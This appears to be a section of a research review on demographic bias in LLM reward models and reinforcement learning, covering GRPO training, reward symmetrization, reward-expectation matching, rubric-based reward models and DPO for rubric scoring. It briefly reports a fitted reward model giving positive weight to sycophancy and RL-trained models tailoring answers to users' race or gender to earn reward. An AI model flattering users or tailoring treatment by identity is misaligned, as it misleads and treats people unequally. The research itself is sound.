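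Other reward models also respond to identity. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) added a sentence such as "I am a woman." to the response instead of the prompt, which shifted the models' preferences between otherwise identical responses. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that the Beaver reward model's accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about stereotypes, differed significantly between demographic groups. This is weaker evidence because the questions about one group may be harder than those about another.

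### How reinforcement learning changed the gaps

Demir and colleagues then trained the starting model with ordinary GRPO for 1,000 steps, using only pairs in which race and gender were irrelevant. The model became more helpful, as measured by the reward model on prompts that didn't mention people. It also became more biased on several measures.

One test was DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. The researchers used 70 scenarios, set everyone's age to 30 and measured the difference between groups in the log odds of "yes". Of the five training methods they compared, ordinary GRPO produced the largest gap. It also produced the lowest accuracy on multiple-choice questions that required equal treatment.

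For open-ended answers, three judge models from 2026 rated whether the advice, the tone and the assumed ability would stay the same for another group, and whether the answer avoided needless remarks about identity. Ordinary GRPO scored lowest on all four. These ratings are noisy. Each judge saw only one answer and had to infer what the answer for the other group would be. Agreement between judges was modest (weighted kappa of 0.26).

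A separate check gives more direct evidence of tailoring. The researchers took the answers written for one group, swapped the demographic words, and had the reward model score them alongside the answers written for the other group. Before reinforcement learning, the two sets got nearly the same rewards. Afterwards, the answers written for the group named in the prompt got higher rewards.

BBQ didn't detect the problem. The model trained with ordinary GRPO showed less bias than the starting model on BBQ's ambiguous questions, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would have concluded that reinforcement learning had reduced bias.

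### Averaging the rewards from both prompts

*Reward symmetrization* gives a response credit for how well it scores under both prompts. After the model writes a response *y* to the prompt *x*, a program swaps its demographic words to make a second version, *τ*(*y*). For example, "she can call her doctor" becomes "he can call his doctor". The reward model scores the original under its own prompt and the swapped version under the counterpart prompt, *x*′. The average replaces the usual reward:

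paired reward = ½[*r*(*x*, *y*) + *r*(*x*′, *τ*(*y*))].

In the bus example, the list of problems scores 7 and 4 and the encouragement scores 5 and 6, so both average 5.5. Training therefore no longer rewards the model for giving the two girls different comments.

However, averaging the two rewards doesn't penalise a large difference between them. Demir and colleagues point out that a response with rewards of 10 and 2 scores higher than one with rewards of 5 and 5. In their experiment, the method reduced stereotypes and differences in advice and tone, but the model began adding unrequested paragraphs about race or gender. The researchers suspect that such paragraphs score well under both prompts.

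The swap is crude. Its fixed rules leave phrases such as "Black Friday" alone, but they can't change names or subtler cues, and they also swap words that refer to other people in the response.

### Comparing responses under the same prompt

Another approach, which Demir and colleagues call *reward expectation matching*, penalises the model when the average rewards for the two groups differ. If *μ* and *μ*′ are the two averages, the penalty is ½(*μ* − *μ*′)². But the averages come from different prompts, and rewards for different prompts have no common scale, so the penalty can be large even when both groups get the same answer.

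*Transformed reward expectation matching* avoids this by comparing the two sets of responses under the same prompt. Under the white girl's prompt, the reward model scores the comments written for her and the comments written for the Black girl, with any demographic words swapped. It then does the same under the Black girl's prompt. The penalty is

½(gap under the first prompt)² + ½(gap under the second prompt)².

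The table applies both penalties to the invented rewards.

| What the model writes | Matching across prompts | Matching under the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A list of problems for both girls | 4.5 | 0 |
| Encouragement for both girls | 0.5 | 0 |
| A list for the white girl, encouragement for the Black girl | 0.5 | 4 |

The first method penalises identical lists most heavily, because the reward model scores the list 7 under one prompt and 4 under the other. The second method penalises only unequal treatment. The list scores 2 points higher than the encouragement under the white girl's prompt and 2 points lower under the Black girl's, so the penalty is 2 + 2 = 4.

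GRPO needs a reward for each response, so the researchers turn the penalty into a correction to each reward. The correction lowers the reward for responses that widen a gap and raises it for responses that narrow one. A setting called *α* controls its strength.

Suppose the model writes three lists and one encouragement for the white girl, and one list and three encouragements for the Black girl. Ordinary GRPO gives each of the white girl's lists a training reward of 0.58 and her encouragement −1.73. With *α* at 0.1, the value the researchers chose, these become 0.47 and −1.13. Her lists still get the higher reward, so training still pushes the model to treat the girls differently, but less strongly. When the researchers raised *α* to 0.2, the DiscrimEval gap shrank further, but the model became less helpful and the judges' scores fell.

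### Gains and remaining failures

When the training data contained only pairs in which identity was irrelevant, the judges scored the transformed method highest. All the methods ended with similar helpfulness. The model's remaining failures were mostly needless remarks or disclaimers about identity rather than different advice.

The methods slowed the growth of bias during reinforcement learning, but none kept it at the starting model's level. For instance, training with the simpler form of reward expectation matching still produced a DiscrimEval gap far above the starting model's.

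The researchers also tried *response matching*, which trains the model to give each next word a similar probability under both prompts. It did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests but much worse on open-ended answers, where small differences in each word's probability can add up to a different answer. When asked how to reach a long-term savings goal, the model began by telling both a white user and a Black user that race was not relevant. But it then recommended Black-led banks and churches to the Black user and cited statistics about Black savers.

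Changing the reward model is another option. *BiasGRPO* (2026) rewards unbiased responses but scores each one separately, so it could miss a difference between two answers that are each acceptable alone. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) train the reward model under a fairness constraint and prove that some of the resulting fairness carries over to the language model. On an employment dataset, one version reduced the gap in average predictions between groups from 0.037 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy.

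That constraint requires the reward model to match human preferences about equally well for each group, so it may not stop the kind of tailoring that Demir and colleagues found. If people preferred lists for white students and encouragement for Black ones, a reward model could copy both preferences perfectly and still satisfy the constraint. Even the version that Choi and colleagues call counterfactual fairness compares averages across groups, not two versions of one prompt.

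Training against one bias can affect others. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports that training three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters against gender bias had noticeable effects on other attributes, although aggregate results improved. Demir and colleagues' training covered only race (Black and white people) and gender (women and men), so its effects on bias related to disability or age are unknown.

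### When demographic information should matter

A model that ignored identity would give bad answers to some requests. Someone who asks for notable female filmmakers needs a different list from someone who asks for male ones, and some health risks differ between women and men. Demir and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that included prompts where identity was relevant. They applied the corrections only to pairs where it was irrelevant and used the ordinary reward for the rest.

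| Result of mixed training | Ordinary GRPO | Reward symmetrization | Transformed matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' scores, identity irrelevant | Lowest | Higher | Higher |
| DiscrimEval gap | Grew | Grew to the same level | Grew to the same level |
| Questions requiring equal treatment | Accuracy fell | Accuracy fell | Accuracy held steady |
| Judges' scores, identity relevant | Fell | Stayed near the start | Stayed near the start |
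| Questions requiring different treatment | Accuracy rose | Accuracy rose | Lower accuracy than the other two |

In open-ended answers, the corrected models still used demographic information where it was relevant. The judges rated their use of it about as highly as ordinary GRPO's, and higher than the starting model's. On multiple-choice questions, however, the transformed method was less accurate when the facts or the law justified distinguishing between groups. It may have made the model slightly too reluctant to do so.

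The most serious failure was on DiscrimEval, where neither correction reduced the bias that reinforcement learning had added to yes-or-no decisions. Both corrections did improve written answers. An employer who found the model's advice to women and men equally good therefore could not assume that its decisions about them were fair.

These results also depend on how the researchers classified the prompts. A language model labelled them using a policy that domain experts helped write, and the researchers acknowledge that people could reasonably disagree with it. For requests where either approach was acceptable, such as advice before a blind date, both corrections raised the judges' scores under both the rubric for irrelevant identity and the one for relevant identity.

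### Adding gender bias to the preference labels

Demir and colleagues used a finished reward model, so their experiment doesn't show where the model's bias came from. One possible source is the preferences used to train it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a known bias in training preferences reaches the final model.

The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person. Women made up at least 90% of the workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. A recommendation fitted the stereotype if it matched a female name with the first job or a male name with the second. A model that ignored names would make stereotypical recommendations half the time.

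Three models from 2025 (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) supplied the preferences, and 52% to 58% fitted the stereotype. The researchers then gave each preference that didn't fit a probability *q* of being reversed, and raised *q* from 0 to 1 in steps. If 55% fitted at first, a *q* of 0.4 would raise the share to 55% + 0.4 × 45% = 73%.

They used these preferences to train five neural reward models, the ordinary kind, which give a score without showing what it depends on. They also fitted a rubric-based reward model, whose score is a weighted sum:

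reward = *β*₁*s*₁ + *β*₂*s*₂ + …,

where each *s* is a response's score on one criterion and each *β* is that criterion's weight. The criteria came from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models. The full rubric had 329 criteria, of which the experiments used 89.

One criterion measures discrimination by having the evaluated model answer the prompt again without the demographic details. A grader then rates from 0 to 4 how much the substance of the answer changed. The score shows that a person's gender affected the answer, but not whom it helped. Weighting the score can therefore penalise unequal treatment, but can't reward a particular direction of it, such as recommending nursing to women and plumbing to men.

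Each reward model then picked the better recommendation for each of 1,000 new people, once under a female name and once under a male name, and the researchers fine-tuned the language models on these picks. As *q* increased, the share of stereotypical recommendations rose substantially with the neural reward models but changed little with the rubric-based one. The same pattern appeared when the models recommended films that either women or men had rated more highly, even though the biased preferences were only about jobs.

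The rubric-based reward model may have resisted the added bias partly because less of its training data was biased. The neural reward models were trained on 400 pairs of job recommendations, all subject to the bias. The rubric-based model was fitted to 200 such pairs and about 600 unaltered rankings from other tasks, so only about a quarter of its data was biased. Training both kinds of model on the same data would separate the effect of using rubrics from the effect of diluting the biased data.

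Visible weights also let developers correct a bias that a rubric does capture. When Gaebler and colleagues fitted a reward model to Gemma's preferences, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) received a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. Changing that weight to a penalty made the trained models' ratings of the same text depend much less on whether the user had said they liked it. A neural reward model with a similar problem would have no single weight to change.

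### Rubric features and biased admissions scores

Three of the same researchers had studied a similar problem in admissions in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026). They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They added bias by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of *b* points, then trained statistical models to predict the altered scores.

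Some of these models used text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a document's content. Others used 396 rubric features that OpenAI's GPT-5 models had extracted from the applications. Most features, such as grades in particular courses, came from transcripts, and the rest from letters, essays and résumés.

A model predicting gender from the embeddings ranked a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman 99.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender, the figure was 81.3%. With rubric features, it was 61.7%.

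This matters because a model can reproduce a bias against women only if it can tell, at least indirectly, who is a woman. The researchers prove that, for bias of this kind,

trained bias = baseline bias + 2*b* × *p*,

where bias is the difference in predicted score between male and female versions of the same application, and *p* is how much more likely the male version looks to be from a man. For the embeddings, *p* was about 0.91 and the baseline was −0.64, a small advantage for women. Adding 1 point to men's scores and taking 1 from women's would therefore give male versions an advantage of about 1.2 points. With rubric features, the advantage stayed close to zero however much bias the researchers added.

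If the programme admitted the top 20% of applicants by the scores predicted from embeddings, it would admit almost no women at the highest level of bias (*b* = 2.5). With the rubric features, it would admit more women than with any other method the researchers tried, and the selected applicants had the highest original scores. But that measure of quality favours the rubric, because the researchers built the rubric from the officers' scoring guide and then judged the results by the officers' scores.

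Rubric features don't block bias that works through a listed criterion. When the researchers gave an unearned advantage to applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, changing an applicant's apparent gender still didn't change the rubric-based predictions. But the quality of the admitted class fell as the advantage grew, because the rubric recorded each applicant's subject. Similarly, if women do more public service, scores biased against women could teach a model to give public service too little weight.

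### How far these results apply to rubric scoring

Demir and colleagues trained their models on open-ended answers, which are more like a teacher's comments than a mark. The DiscrimEval gap grew, which suggests that the effects can spread from written answers to yes-or-no decisions, but making those decisions without a rubric is a different task from scoring an essay's claim, evidence and spelling.

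The job recommendations are less comparable to essay grading. A model could follow a stereotype by recommending different jobs to a woman and a man without rating either as less able, so it could still give their essays equal marks. The admissions study is more comparable, because GPT-5 models assessed separate criteria and a formula combined the results using weights learned from past scores. A teacher who adds up marks in a spreadsheet does much the same, but chooses the weights.

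In *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, Nam and Demszky (2026) trained models on rubric scoring. Seven models rated transcripts of American school lessons, using rubrics that experts had applied to the same lessons. The researchers added irrelevant facts about the teacher and measured how far the average rating moved. The table shows the results for classroom management, on a scale of 1 to 7.

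| Judge model | Stronger rather than weaker formal education | White woman rather than Black man |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026) | +1.26 | −0.47 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | +0.37 | −0.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | +0.56 | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | +0.47 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | +0.45 | −0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 3B (2024) | +1.11 | −0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | +1.01 | −0.21 |

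Repeating the prompt without any facts about the teacher moved the average by no more than 0.05. Six of the seven models gave the same lesson a significantly lower rating when the teacher was described as a white woman. Information about education had a larger effect in every model, even though the transcript was the same and the rubric was about the lesson.

Instructions to consider only relevant information were largely ineffective, and so was standard direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a reward model. In Nam and Demszky's version of DPO, the model explains its rating twice, once with the irrelevant fact in the prompt and once without it. The model is then trained to be more likely to give the explanation it wrote without the fact, even when the fact is in the prompt.

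On its own, this kind of training often led a model to give every lesson the same rating, which made it perfectly invariant but left it with no construct sensitivity. Also training on the experts' scores prevented this. In the four Llama and Qwen models, the combined method reduced the effect of irrelevant facts by 84% on average and improved the models' rank correlation with the experts by 52%.

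This is the best evidence that training can make rubric scores both fairer and more accurate, but the 84% figure isn't specific to race and gender. The training examples covered only statements about a teacher's experience. The method also needs trusted expert scores, which many schools and employers don't have.

None of these experiments changed the rubric that the trained model had to apply. A model that has learned to ignore facts about a teacher or student might also respond less to a change in the rubric, or it might respond more because fewer distractions affect its scores. Researchers could test this by having the model mark the same essays before and after training, first with the demographic labels swapped and then with a rubric that no longer counts spelling.
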